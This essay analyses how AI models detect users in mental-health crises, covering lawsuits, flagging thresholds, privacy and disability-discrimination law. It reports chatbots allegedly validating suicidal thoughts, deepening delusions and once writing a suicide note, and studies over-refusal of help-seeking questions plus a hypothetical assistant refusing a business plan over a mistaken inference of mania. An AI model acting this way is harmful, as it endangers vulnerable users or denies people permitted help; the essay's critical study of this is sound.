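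ChatGPT recognised what Rottenberg had told it. It called her brave and gave her a six-step plan that included professional help, emergency contacts and the 988 crisis line. It refused twice to write a suicide note, then wrote one the third time she asked. Psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who read the log, told NPR that the bot was responding to Rottenberg's request and not necessarily to her state of mind. Whiteside would have first discussed what the suicidal thoughts had been like that day and what had happened just before them. She would also have explored why Rottenberg did not want to tell her therapist. Laura Reiley, Rottenberg's mother, thinks her daughter found the advice easy to ignore because it was mostly bullet points.

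A more sensitive classifier would have made little difference here, because the model already had an explicit statement. The failure was in the response.

### What the lawsuits allege

Reiley and her husband chose not to sue, but many other families have. The companies can contest the allegations in their complaints. Much of the detail below comes from Edelson PC (2026), a law firm that represents several of the plaintiffs and advertises for more. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes the last case in the table.

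| Person | Allegation | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine, 16, died in April 2025 | ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family | One of the coordinated cases in San Francisco |
| Sewell Setzer, 14, died in 2024 | A Character.AI chatbot contributed to his death | Settlement agreed in January 2026 |
| Suzanne Adams, 83, killed by her son, who then killed himself, in August 2025 | ChatGPT intensified the son's paranoid delusions, including about her | A federal judge let the case proceed in April 2026 |
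| Jonathan Gavalas, 36, died in October 2025 | Google's Gemini drew him into a delusional world | Complaint filed in March 2026 |
| A Californian man with bipolar disorder | ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide | Complaint filed in San Francisco |

None of these steps is a finding about what a chatbot caused. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the Setzer suit after the agreement to settle and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case. The ruling in the Adams case was procedural. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the judge decided the overlap with state cases was not enough reason to stop the federal one.

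The San Francisco court first coordinated twelve cases in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI says, a service, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

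Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) summarises the main charge as making unfounded claims of safety. A state could win on that charge without proving that better detection would have saved any particular person.

### Would detection have prevented the deaths?

A flag prevents a death only if the user would have died without it, somebody acts on it, the user accepts or receives help, and the help works. Even among seriously distressed people, few would have died without a flag. The US figures cited earlier imply about one suicide a year for every 255 adults with suicidal thoughts. If, hypothetically, a response reached all of these adults and cut their risk of death by a quarter, an operator would need about 1,000 correct flags to prevent one death. If it reached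 only half of them, the operator would need about 2,000. Both totals would be lower if people who describe a plan to an assistant are at higher risk than the average, as they probably are. Correct flags can also do good without preventing a death, such as by getting someone treatment months earlier.

Rottenberg's case shows how hard it is to know what an alert would have changed. Reiley told NPR that without the chatbot, more of her daughter's distress would probably have spilled over into her relationships, and her daughter might still be alive. In an essay reposted by the blog Up@dawn 2.0 (2025), Reiley writes that the chatbot, Harry, "didn't kill Sophie" but catered to her impulse to hide the worst. Rottenberg told her parents she was suicidal two months before her death. She was living with them, and they had already found her a therapist and doctors. An alert might have shown them how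 much worse things were than she admitted, or it might have added little to what they knew.

The lawsuits can't settle the general question either, because most begin with a death or a serious injury, and people who got the same replies and recovered have no reason to sue. To estimate what detection achieves, researchers would have to follow similar users who did and did not get a response and compare the two groups.

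### What a false alarm costs

The mildest harm from a mistake is a worse answer. In August 2025, health economist Ryan McBain and colleagues published a study of how chatbots handled questions about suicide, separate from their later work on public ChatGPT conversations. According to Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling?*, 13 clinical psychologists and psychiatrists rated 30 questions by how much a response could contribute to self-harm. The researchers then asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each question 100 times.

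ChatGPT appropriately gave direct answers to all of the very-low-risk questions about suicide and none of the very-high-risk ones. But 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds* reports that it directly answered 78% of high-risk questions and only 73% of low-risk ones, when it should have answered the low-risk ones more often. It was particularly reluctant to answer questions about getting help, including one about the best online resources for someone who has had suicidal thoughts. Gemini tended to avoid direct answers whatever the risk.

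These results overstate the harm if the indirect answers still included a useful phone number. The models also date from 2024, and Anthropic's much lower refusal rate for harmless requests on such subjects suggests that newer ones do better. Still, someone who asks where to find help and gets a hedged answer hasn't got what they asked for, and they may not ask again. McBain told the Harvard Gazette that models shouldn't penalise people for sharing how they feel. He would have a chatbot acknowledge the difficulty and give a hotline number, and reserve a different kind of flag for someone who keeps asking about suicide from different angles.

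A false alarm can also be insulting. A woman who is being stalked may already have told police who didn't believe her, and an assistant that treats her fear as a symptom gives her another reason to stop reporting the stalking. If the alarm reaches a relative or an employer, the stigma can remain after the mistake is discovered, because it is hard to prove that one is not mentally ill.

Users who expect a heavy-handed response can learn to hide their distress. In *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2020), Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber asked 66 therapy clients why they had concealed suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Seventy percent feared practical consequences, above all involuntary hospitalisation. An assistant that withdraws from the conversation, as OLMo did, might also lead users to hide their distress.

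Concealment also lowers sensitivity. If the detector catches 90% of at-risk users, and one in five of those users then stops mentioning anything it could detect, its sensitivity falls to 72%. The operator might not notice, because the missed users would look healthy.

### Police, hospitals and schools

In a welfare check, police visit someone to find out whether they are safe. A false alarm could bring officers to a novelist's door at midnight, in view of the neighbours, because a character wrote a farewell letter. In some checks, officers have shot the person they came to help. The danger is greater for someone who is frightened of the police or slow to follow instructions, as a person in a psychotic episode can be, so a check can be dangerous even when the flag was correct.

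A check may lead to detention in hospital. In *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy studied the effects of involuntary admission in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where some doctors hospitalise people much more readily than others and chance largely determines which doctor a person sees. Among people whom some doctors would have admitted and others would not, involuntary admission roughly doubled both the risk of being charged with a violent crime and the risk of dying by suicide or overdose in the next three months. Lost earnings and housing may be part of the reason.

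The study's results concern doubtful cases, in which doctors could disagree about admission. They don't show that admission harms people whom every doctor would admit, and admission may well save some of those people. An assistant probably flags many doubtful cases because it has only text to go on, though a doctor would normally examine the person before any admission.

Schools already act on automated flags. Gaggle, a US company, scans students' school accounts for signs of self-harm, violence and other problems. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that the district in Lawrence, Kansas, received about 1,200 Gaggle alerts in ten months, and that officials judged almost two-thirds of them non-issues. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, or about one for every seven alerts.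 That figure doesn't show how many of them were necessary.

Alerts can also find students in real danger. In a 2023 study by Lynsay Ayer and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, school staff said this kind of software had identified at-risk students they would otherwise have missed. But the researchers found very little evidence on how accurate it was or whether it improved students' mental health. Unlike an assistant, a school has a counsellor who knows the student and can talk to them the same day.

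### A rule for when to act

How sure a system should be before it acts depends on the action. Let *p* be the probability that the user is a true case. Let *B* be the benefit of acting on a true case and *H* the harm of acting on a false one, both compared with doing nothing. The expected value of acting is then

*p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *H*

Acting is better than doing nothing when this is above zero, so when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*. Adding *p* × *H* to both sides gives *p* × (*B* + *H*) > *H*, and therefore

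*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

The values in this table are illustrative. The last column is *B* / *H*, the largest number of false alarms that one correct flag can justify.

| Response | *H* | *B* | Act above | False alarms per correct flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline banner | 1 | 100 | 1% | 100 |
| Banner that users find more intrusive | 5 | 100 | 5% | 20 |
| Calling the police | 50 | 100 | 33% | 2 |
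| Calling the police, with half the benefit | 50 | 50 | 50% | 1 |
| Calling the police, for someone they are likely to harm | 150 | 100 | 60% | 0.67 |

For users whom a detector has flagged, *p* is the detector's positive predictive value. In the earlier example, 6% of flags were correct at 99% specificity, which is enough to justify showing a banner but far too low to justify calling the police. At 99.9% specificity, 39% were correct, just above the 33% threshold for calling the police. That margin is too small for the decision to rest on guessed values, because if the benefit of calling the police is 75 instead of 100, the threshold rises to 40% and the same flags no longer justify a call.

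The rule can mislead because it compares an action only with doing nothing. If a banner and a police visit had the same benefit of 100, the banner would always be the better choice because it does less harm. Calling the police makes sense only if it adds benefit beyond the banner's. Suppose the banner's benefit is 10 and its harm 0.1, which leaves its threshold at 1%. Moving from the banner to the police then adds 90 in benefit and 49.9 in harm, so it is worthwhile above a probability of 49.9 / (90 + 49.9), or about 36%.

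Harm to people who are truly at risk belongs in *B*, because a clumsy response reduces the benefit and can make it negative. Suppose a police visit is worth 200 when it helps a suicidal person and costs 50 when it makes things worse. These are the results for different success rates, with *H* still at 50:

| Visits that help | *B* | Act above |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 33% |
| 30% | 25 | 67% |
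| 10% | −25 | Never |

In the bottom row, the police shouldn't be called even when the detector's estimated probability is 100%. If involuntary admission harms doubtful cases as much as the Allegheny County study suggests, some real interventions may belong in that row. A developer using one of them would gain more from finding a better response, such as a trained counsellor who can join the chat, than from a more accurate detector. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins suggested something like this to NPR.

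Asking a question is another way to avoid a bad choice, because the answer changes *p*. Suppose there is a 15% chance that the tide-table user is manic. If they say they are exhausted, the probability might fall to 5%, and if they say they have never felt better, it might rise to 40%. Asking has almost no downside, and a response that would be unjustified at 15% may be reasonable at 40%.

### Disputed values, uneven harms and liability

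The harm of a night in a psychiatric ward can't be measured on the same scale as the loss of a life, but every policy on flags implies a ratio between them. An operator that calls the police on flags that are correct 10% of the time accepts nine false visits for each correct one. Stating the policy this way lets people who have survived a suicide attempt or been mistakenly detained argue about it.

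The dispute also matters more for some responses than for others. With *H* at 1, a banner's threshold stays below 5% for any *B* from 20 to 1,000, so flags that are 6% correct justify a banner throughout that range. With *B* at 100, the threshold for calling the police rises from 20% to 67% as *H* goes from 25 to 200, so flags that are 39% correct would justify a call at the low end of that range but not at the high end. For choices like these, the process for setting the threshold matters as much as the numbers. McBain argues that experts should decide which questions chatbots may answer and that a medical association or a legislature should endorse the result, and thresholds could be set the same way.

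A more serious difficulty is that suicidal users get the help while healthy users bear the harm of false alarms, such as police visits. People who don't know which group they will be in might accept this trade in advance, much as they accept false fire alarms. That argument fails for people who can predict that they will be wrongly flagged, such as a novelist who writes about suicide every week or someone whose dialect the detector misreads. The formula can partly account for this if the operator sets *H* higher for people whom a response is likely to hurt more, and counts a person's tenth false alarm as worse than their first. The operator can also refuse to impose certain harms on anyone when the probability that they are suicidal is low, however large the total benefit. That rule goes beyond the formula, which adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are.

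Missed cases can also lead to lawsuits, which gives companies a further reason to act. After a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, families sued OpenAI for failing to report the shooter. According to Michigan Public (2026), the suits allege that OpenAI's systems had flagged her account for "gun violence activity and planning". Edelson PC, which filed the suits, says that safety staff wanted to notify the police but leadership overruled them. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police, but OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that it disputes the claims about its internal decisions. In a case about a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it had no way of knowing about the attack in advance and had no legal duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU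 Shooter's Crimes*. A similar suit, over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib, alleges that ChatGPT didn't alert emergency services when he expressed suicidal thoughts.

Suppose a company expects each missed case to cost it another 400 in damages and bad publicity. Acting on a true case is then worth 500 to the company instead of 100, and its threshold for calling the police falls from 33% to 9%. It would now accept ten false visits for each correct one, although each false visit does as much harm as before. Liability might also lead a company to decide that it is safer not to look for such cases, because the Tumbler Ridge suits rely on the claim that OpenAI had flagged and reviewed the account.

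Liability can also improve decisions, because a company that would otherwise ignore harm to its users may need the threat of a lawsuit to give *B* its proper weight. But the threat adds little weight to *H*, because someone who gets a needless police visit is much less likely to sue than a bereaved family. Regulators could partly correct this by making companies publish how many alerts they send, how many turn out to be right and what happens to the people concerned.

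## Consent and the privacy of inferred health information

A user who tells an assistant about three sleepless nights has agreed to talk to it. The company that runs the assistant can use what they write in four other ways, and each needs its own justification.

| What the company does | For the tide-table user | What real consent would need |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the conversation | The assistant replies about tides and the letter | Opening the app and typing |
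| Assesses the user | A classifier scores the chat for signs of mania | Knowing that it looks for mania and what a flag leads to |
| Stores the result | "Possibly manic" stays on the account | Knowing how long it stays and how to delete it |
| Uses it for research or training | The chat joins thousands of others in a dataset | A choice that doesn't affect access to the assistant |
| Discloses it | A relative or the police learn of the suspicion | Naming who may learn of it, and when |

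A user may welcome one of these and hate another. The tide-table user, for example, might be glad to be asked about sleep but horrified if their manager heard about it.

An assistant can't reply sensibly without interpreting the user, so conversation and assessment are hard to separate completely. A friend doesn't ask permission to notice that you sound exhausted. It seems fair to treat typing a message as consent to inferences used only to shape the reply, but not to a label that stays on an account or reaches people the user wasn't talking to.

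Terms of service can plausibly cover the conversation itself, but they are poor evidence of consent to health inferences drawn from it, since few people read them and anyone who refuses a clause can't use the service. Users also can't tell from a phrase such as "to keep our users safe" that a model will judge whether they are psychotic. Asking "May we check whether you are manic?" when signs appear reveals the suspicion to someone who may be in no state to consider the question. The remaining option is to ask separately in advance, at sign-up or in the settings, but many people will skip the question, as they probably do with Trusted Contact.

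### Three earlier cases

In October 2014, the British charity Samaritans launched Radar, a free Twitter plug-in. It searched the tweets of everyone a subscriber followed and emailed the subscriber when it found phrases that suggested distress. Samaritans acknowledges that nobody told the people being monitored or asked for their consent. People with mental health problems objected that users would start to censor their tweets, and others warned that bullies could use the alerts. Samaritans suspended Radar after nine days, closed it the following March and deleted the data.

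Samaritans had argued that Radar raised no privacy issue because the tweets were public. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, disagreed in a letter reproduced in full in Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015). It reasoned that Radar singled people out to treat them differently, and that an email from Samaritans carries more weight than the original tweet. Media reports suggested that only 4% of the alerts were genuine, or 24 false alerts for each correct one. The ICO questioned whether a system with such a low success rate could be fair, so a detector's predictive value can affect whether it is lawful. The ICO concluded that Radar was "unlikely to be compliant" with the law at the time.

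Facebook ran its own detector on its users' posts. When it began expanding the system beyond the US in November 2017, it left out the EU. Facebook's *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017) reported more than 100 wellness checks by first responders in a month. A year later, according to Becker's Hospital Review, Mark Zuckerberg said Facebook had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in the previous year.

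Becker's attributes the EU's exclusion to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but that law took effect six months after Facebook announced the exclusion. An older EU directive already restricted the use of health data, so privacy law may still have been the reason. Facebook never confirmed this. It cited "sensitivities" that it declined to discuss with Fortune (2017), and it wouldn't give VICE News an exact reason.

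Facebook (2020) announced that it was bringing some of the technology to the EU to find posts that probably broke its rules on suicide and self-harm and make them less visible. Facebook can do this by judging only the post, but it has to judge the writer before sending someone to their home. In a 2021 update to *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018), it drew a similar distinction, describing its algorithms as identifying content and not as diagnosing anyone. But a "suicidal" label on a first-person post is also information about its writer.

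Crisis Text Line, a US non-profit, answers text messages from people in crisis. Reierson (2024), a former volunteer, documents in *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”* that the organisation's website once promised never to share texters' data for commercial use. The promise was gone by July 2017. In January 2018 a new for-profit company, Loris.ai, received a licence to use transcripts with identifying details removed, and built customer service software. Both organisations had the same chief executive. Politico reported the arrangement in January 2022, and Crisis Text Line ended it three days later. Crisis Text Line said in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* that it had asked Loris to delete the data and that Loris had not accessed any since the beginning of 2020.

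People who texted Crisis Text Line had received a link to its terms of service, which allowed broad uses of their data. The technology scholar danah boyd, a founding board member of the charity, writes in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022), "A ToS is not consent." She knew that nobody in crisis would read the terms, and cared more that counsellors could tell texters about a codeword that deleted their data. EPIC, a US privacy group, holds that commercial use of crisis messages crosses an ethical line, however thoroughly identifying details are removed. Removing those details reduces the risk that someone will recognise a texter, but gives the texter no say in whether their messages help to build a product.

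Still, boyd defends several uses without explicit consent, including training counsellors on past conversations and ranking incoming texts by urgency. Her test is roughly whether the use helps people in crisis. That is a better test than whether the terms of service permit the use, but it is easy to pass. She voted for Loris because she hoped that training more people in crisis skills would reduce the need for a helpline. She now regrets the vote. Asking texters for consent once they were safe would have been a useful check on the board's optimism.

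She also supports alerting emergency services without consent when a texter's life is in immediate danger. This may well be right, but a company that does the same is acting without consent and shouldn't say that users agreed to it.

### European law

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits companies from processing health data unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent, which must be specific and informed, and the person can withdraw it at any time. Ticking a box for general terms doesn't meet that standard. Another exception allows processing to protect someone's life, but only if they are physically or legally incapable of consenting, so it may not cover a manic user who can still type fluently.

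Under EU law, a guess about someone's health can count as health data. In 2022, the CJEU, the EU's highest court, considered a Lithuanian law that put certain officials' private interests online, including their partners' names (case C-184/20). A partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation. The law blog Inside Privacy summarises the ruling as saying that Article 9 of the GDPR covers any data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information", including health status. In a 2023 case about Meta, the same court held that Article 9's prohibition on processing such data applies whether or not the information is correct. Someone wrongly flagged for psychosis therefore gets the same protection as someone correctly flagged, which is sensible because the mistake could affect a healthy person for years.

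Taken literally, though, the ruling covers a great many ordinary chats, because even a question about ibuprofen reveals something about health. It would be more practical to apply Article 9 only when a company sets out to learn about someone's health. The Meta ruling makes that reading difficult, because the court also held that the company's aim doesn't matter.

Article 22 restricts decisions that are fully automated and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If the decision relies on health data, the company needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A helpline banner probably has no such effect, but an automatic message to a relative might. Adding a human reviewer takes a decision outside these limits only if the reviewer actually makes the decision. In a 2023 case, the court treated a credit score itself as the decision where lenders relied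 on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply to flags that staff always approve within a few seconds.

The EU may soon change some of these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that would add an exception to Article 9 for AI. In their joint opinion, the EU's data protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS, read the exception as covering sensitive data that a developer picks up incidentally and can't avoid, but not data the developer needs for its purpose. They also want the law to make clear that the exception excludes data from users' prompts. A mania detector wouldn't qualify for either reason, because its purpose is to find health information and it gets that information from prompts. According to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*, the authorities want Article 22, which covers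 automated decisions, to remain a prohibition with exceptions.

None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026. It keeps the existing definition of personal data, according to *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that it would also let companies train AI on personal data where they have a "legitimate interest", though people would have the right to object. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February, and negotiations start after that.

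A separate omnibus on AI has already received final approval. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), it lets providers of high-risk systems, among others, use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only where "strictly necessary". Privacy can conflict with fairness here. Rai and colleagues needed to know participants' race to show that a depression model worked badly for Black participants.

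### American law

The main US medical privacy law, HIPAA, applies to health insurers, most healthcare providers, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and contractors that handle data for them. A company that offers a general assistant directly to the public is usually none of these. HIPAA protects the message "I have not slept for three days" when a user types it into a hospital's patient portal, but not when they type it into ChatGPT at home.

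The same model can be used with or without HIPAA protections, depending on the account. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) describe a HIPAA configuration for organisations that sign a Business Associate Agreement, the contract the law requires when a contractor handles protected health information. Personal accounts have no equivalent, however sensitive the messages are.

Washington State's My Health My Data Act (2023) covers information about mental health, including information a company infers from other data by machine learning. A company needs the user's opt-in consent to collect this information, unless it is necessary for a product or service the user asked for. Sharing the information requires separate opt-in consent, with the same exception. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent.

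Companies and users could disagree about whether the exception for necessary data covers crisis detection. A company could argue that an assistant has to notice a crisis to be safe. A user who asked for a resignation letter could reply that they didn't ask for an assessment of their mental state.

Anthropic's *Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy*, written for Washington and states with similar laws, covers information that someone could use to infer a user's health. Its listed purposes are connecting health apps, preventing abuse and meeting legal or policy obligations, and improving services with aggregated data. Helping a user in crisis isn't listed, although Anthropic may consider the helpline banner part of the service or rely on its general privacy policy. Anthropic could clarify this by adding a sentence about the classifier to the policy.

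### What companies store and review

Since 25 August 2026, Claude has left health and other sensitive topics out of its memory unless the user turns on a setting to include them. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a user who wants meal plans that account for a gluten allergy. Once the setting is on, Claude shows a notice each time it saves something sensitive. It doesn't go back and save earlier disclosures, and it removes the sensitive entries if the user turns the setting off.

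This comes close to proper consent for storage, because the question is separate, the default is no, and refusing doesn't cost the user the assistant. But it covers less than a user might assume. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*:

- Paying users have a separate setting, on by default, that lets Claude search their old chats when they ask it to. A disclosure that never entered memory can still turn up that way.
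- Deleting a chat doesn't delete the memories that Claude made from it.
- On a workplace account, the employer can't view or edit an individual's memories in the settings, but administrators can export them. They can also export "incognito" chats.

The default also depends on Claude recognising a sensitive topic. A note that a user "stays up all night when they have a new idea" could describe working habits or a symptom of mania. Dash and colleagues found that a similar policy at OpenAI didn't keep health information out of ChatGPT's memories. When the default does work, the assistant forgets the user's health and sleep, and so loses much of the baseline it would need to notice a manic episode.

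Memory settings don't control who else reads a conversation. In August 2025 OpenAI said that it sent chats about plans to harm other people to human reviewers, who could refer an imminent threat to the police. It said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Companies also use chats for research, and Axios doesn't mention whether OpenAI and Anthropic asked users before scanning their chats for Transluce's study. The risk to any one user is small, since Transluce received only anonymised patterns. But asking is feasible, since Stamatis and colleagues used only conversations from Ash users who had agreed to it.

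### Consent given in advance

People with bipolar disorder sometimes know well what they will want to do in a manic episode and how much they will regret it. A self-binding directive is a document in which a person who is well asks others to act in a certain way during a future episode, even if that person objects at the time.

*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of people in the UK who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. Of the 565 who explained their views, 463 (82%) endorsed self-binding directives, 37 were ambivalent and 65 were opposed. Among supporters, 89% said their main reason was that their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. Opponents cited practical problems and human rights, and some considered their thinking during episodes valid.

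Another 367 people completed the survey without giving reasons, and they may have been less enthusiastic. If none of them supported the idea, overall support would still be 50%. The survey concerned psychiatric treatment, so it can't show how many people would want an assistant to hold them to anything.

Suppose the tide-table user has had a manic episode before. In a good month, perhaps with their psychiatrist, they might write:

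- If I say I've slept under four hours for two nights and feel great, remind me of this note.
- If I then want to resign or move my savings, wait 48 hours before helping.
- Suggest that I ring my sister. Message her yourself only if I talk about dying.
- Don't contact the police or my employer.
- Help me with everything else as usual.
- Ask me every six months whether I still want this.

The note lists things that an assistant can observe and avoids "if I become manic", which would leave the hardest judgement to the model. The assistant could even use measured sleep data, because Claude has been able to read health and fitness data, including sleep quality, for paying US users since January 2026. Software should enforce the 48 hours, because the models in the timing tests described earlier often failed to act on elapsed time.

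A flag is also more likely to be correct when the user has a directive. With the three eight-week episodes assumed earlier, such a user is manic in about 1.4% of weeks. At that rate, 57% of flags from the earlier detector with 99% specificity would be correct, compared with 6% for users in general. This assumes the detector is equally accurate for people with bipolar disorder, whose ordinary good moods may be harder to tell from mania.

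Revocation is the difficult part. A note that the user can cancel instantly is only a reminder, which is all Claude's current settings allow, since users can delete notes from memory in seconds. But if nobody can cancel the note, a healthy person who has changed their mind is stuck with an old decision. Giving the sister a veto would help only as long as the user trusts her.

A better rule would make revocation immediate unless the signs in the note are present. Suppose the user writes, on their third day awake, "Cancel that, I've never felt better." The assistant shouldn't treat the wish to cancel as a symptom, because then nobody could revoke a directive. The reported lack of sleep and high energy are separate evidence, and they match the signs the user described in the note while well. The assistant would explain why the 48-hour wait still applies, and cancel the note when the wait ends.

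If the user withdraws permission to message their sister, it should end at once, even if they seem manic. They may have fallen out with her or be afraid of her, and a disclosure can't be taken back. A delayed letter, however, can still go out on Thursday. Some delays cause harm, such as when a job offer expires tonight, so the note should let a person the user has named end the delay early.

An assistant can't establish whether a user has decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at the time. In a hospital, a doctor would normally assess capacity before overriding a refusal. English law presumes that adults have capacity and doesn't treat an unwise decision as proof that they lack it. This is a good reason to limit a directive to short delays.

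Users in the EU also have the right to withdraw consent. Once they do, the company would probably have no legal basis for continuing to check their messages for signs of mania, whatever they had asked for earlier. A waiting period that applies regardless of the user's health might avoid this problem. The user could set the assistant to hold every resignation letter for 48 hours, much as gamblers ask casinos to turn them away, and the assistant would not have to judge whether they were ill. Claude already offers a milder tool of this kind, with optional break reminders and quiet hours that users set in advance.

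The user could also write the letter in ten minutes with a different assistant or in a blank document. Any such directive depends partly on the user not bothering to get around it, so it would probably work better in the first days of an episode than at its height.

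## Disability discrimination law

In a hypothetical case, a user asks an assistant at one in the morning for help with a business plan for a bicycle repair shop. Their messages are long and enthusiastic, and they mention that they have hardly slept all week. The assistant infers that they have bipolar disorder, declines to help with a big financial decision "right now", and suggests talking to a doctor. The user doesn't have the disorder and is losing sleep because they have a newborn baby and their bank wants to see the plan by Friday.

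American and British law both protect some people who are wrongly believed to be disabled, which could include users whom an assistant misjudges. The two countries differ on which of these people they protect, and American law may not apply to online assistants at all.

### Being "regarded as" disabled

The main US statute is the *Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, As Amended*, or ADA. It covers people who have a physical or mental impairment that substantially limits a major life activity, people with a record of such an impairment, and people "regarded as" having an impairment. A healthy person belongs to the last group if someone mistakenly believes they have an impairment and, for that reason, treats them in a way the ADA prohibits. Congress lists "overprotective rules and policies" in the statute's findings as a form of discrimination that disabled people face, so a refusal made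 out of kindness can still be the kind of treatment the law is meant to address.

"Regarded as" coverage has an exception for impairments that are transitory and minor, where transitory means lasting six months or less. The federal regulations, in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability by Public Accommodations*, make this an objective test. The business has to show that the impairment would be both transitory and minor if the person really had it, and the business's own opinion of how serious it was doesn't count. The result therefore depends on what the assistant inferred:

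| Inference | Transitory? | Minor? | Is the user covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bipolar disorder | No | No | Yes |
| A single manic episode | Usually | No | Probably |
| A week of bad sleep | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

The regulations name bipolar disorder among the conditions that virtually always count as disabilities, and an episodic condition counts even while the person is well. A week of bad sleep, by contrast, may not even be an impairment.

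The user would have to prove which inference the assistant made and that it refused for that reason, which could be very hard. If the assistant says only that it can't help with the request, the user may never suspect that their health was involved. The matched requests described earlier could provide evidence that a system treats people with a diagnosis differently, though they wouldn't show what happened in a particular chat.

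A stored note would make the user's case easier to prove. The ADA protects people with a record of an impairment, including anyone "misclassified" as having had one. If "likely bipolar" stays in the assistant's memory and affects its replies for months, the user could argue that they have such a record. The company could respond that a tentative note is not a classification.

### What a business may refuse

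Title III of the ADA applies to businesses open to the public. Under its regulations, a business can't deny someone a service because of disability or give them a worse one. It also can't give them a separate service unless that is necessary to serve them as effectively as others. Declining to write the business plan is a denial. Writing the plan but leaving out the financial projections would probably be an unequal service, and quietly moving the user to a more cautious model might be a separate one.

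Title III also restricts eligibility criteria that "tend to screen out" disabled people. Even if the company has no policy about bipolar disorder and only tells the assistant not to help with large financial commitments when a user shows signs of mania, it would have to show that this criterion was necessary for the service it offers.

The company also could not easily describe the refusal as a referral to a doctor. eCFR's *Specific Requirements* allows a business to refer a disabled customer elsewhere for something outside its specialty if it would do the same for any other customer, but this assistant writes business plans for everyone else. It could suggest a doctor for the sleeplessness and still write the plan.

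The company's best defence is probably safety. A business may impose requirements that are necessary for safe operation, but it must base them on actual risks, not on "speculation, stereotypes, or generalizations". In *Matheis, Jr. v. CSL Plasma Inc* (2019), as summarised by Justia, CSL stopped a donor from giving plasma when he brought a new service dog. Its policy excluded anyone who used a service animal to manage anxiety or had daily prescriptions for more than two anxiety medications. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against CSL because the company had no adequate evidence that it based its exclusion of people with psychiatric service animals on actual risk.

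CSL could at least point to a plausible danger, since a donor who panics with a needle in their arm could get hurt. An AI company would need evidence that helping people with bipolar disorder write business plans causes harm, and that refusing reduces it. It would also have to defend its detector. A court could reasonably call a rule that refused everyone flagged a generalisation, because in the earlier example with 99% specificity, it would turn away about 16 healthy users for each user who was ill.

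Title III has a separate "direct threat" rule, which lets a business exclude someone who poses a significant risk to the health or safety of others. The business must assess the individual, using current medical knowledge or the best available objective evidence. It must consider how severe the risk is, how long it will last, how likely injury is and whether changing its practices would reduce the danger. The user could lose their savings if the bicycle shop fails, but that doesn't threaten anyone else's safety.

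The Great Lakes ADA Center's *Direct Threat Under the ADA* explains that courts let employers exclude a worker whose job would put that worker at serious risk. The Title III rule mentions only danger to others. A company could still argue that its general safety requirements are allowed to protect the customer too, as a fairground's height limit does. That argument has some force when a suicidal user asks about lethal doses, but very little when a user asks for a cash-flow forecast.

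The ADA also doesn't require disabled people to accept an accommodation or service they don't want, and a business can't exclude them from its ordinary programme because it runs a special one for them. If the assistant offered a gentler mode that avoided financial topics, the user could turn it down and ask for the business plan.

### If the inference is right

The refusal is no easier to defend if the user does have bipolar disorder and has been well for two years. The diagnosis is not evidence that the user can't plan a business, and the company would now face a claim from someone with an actual disability.

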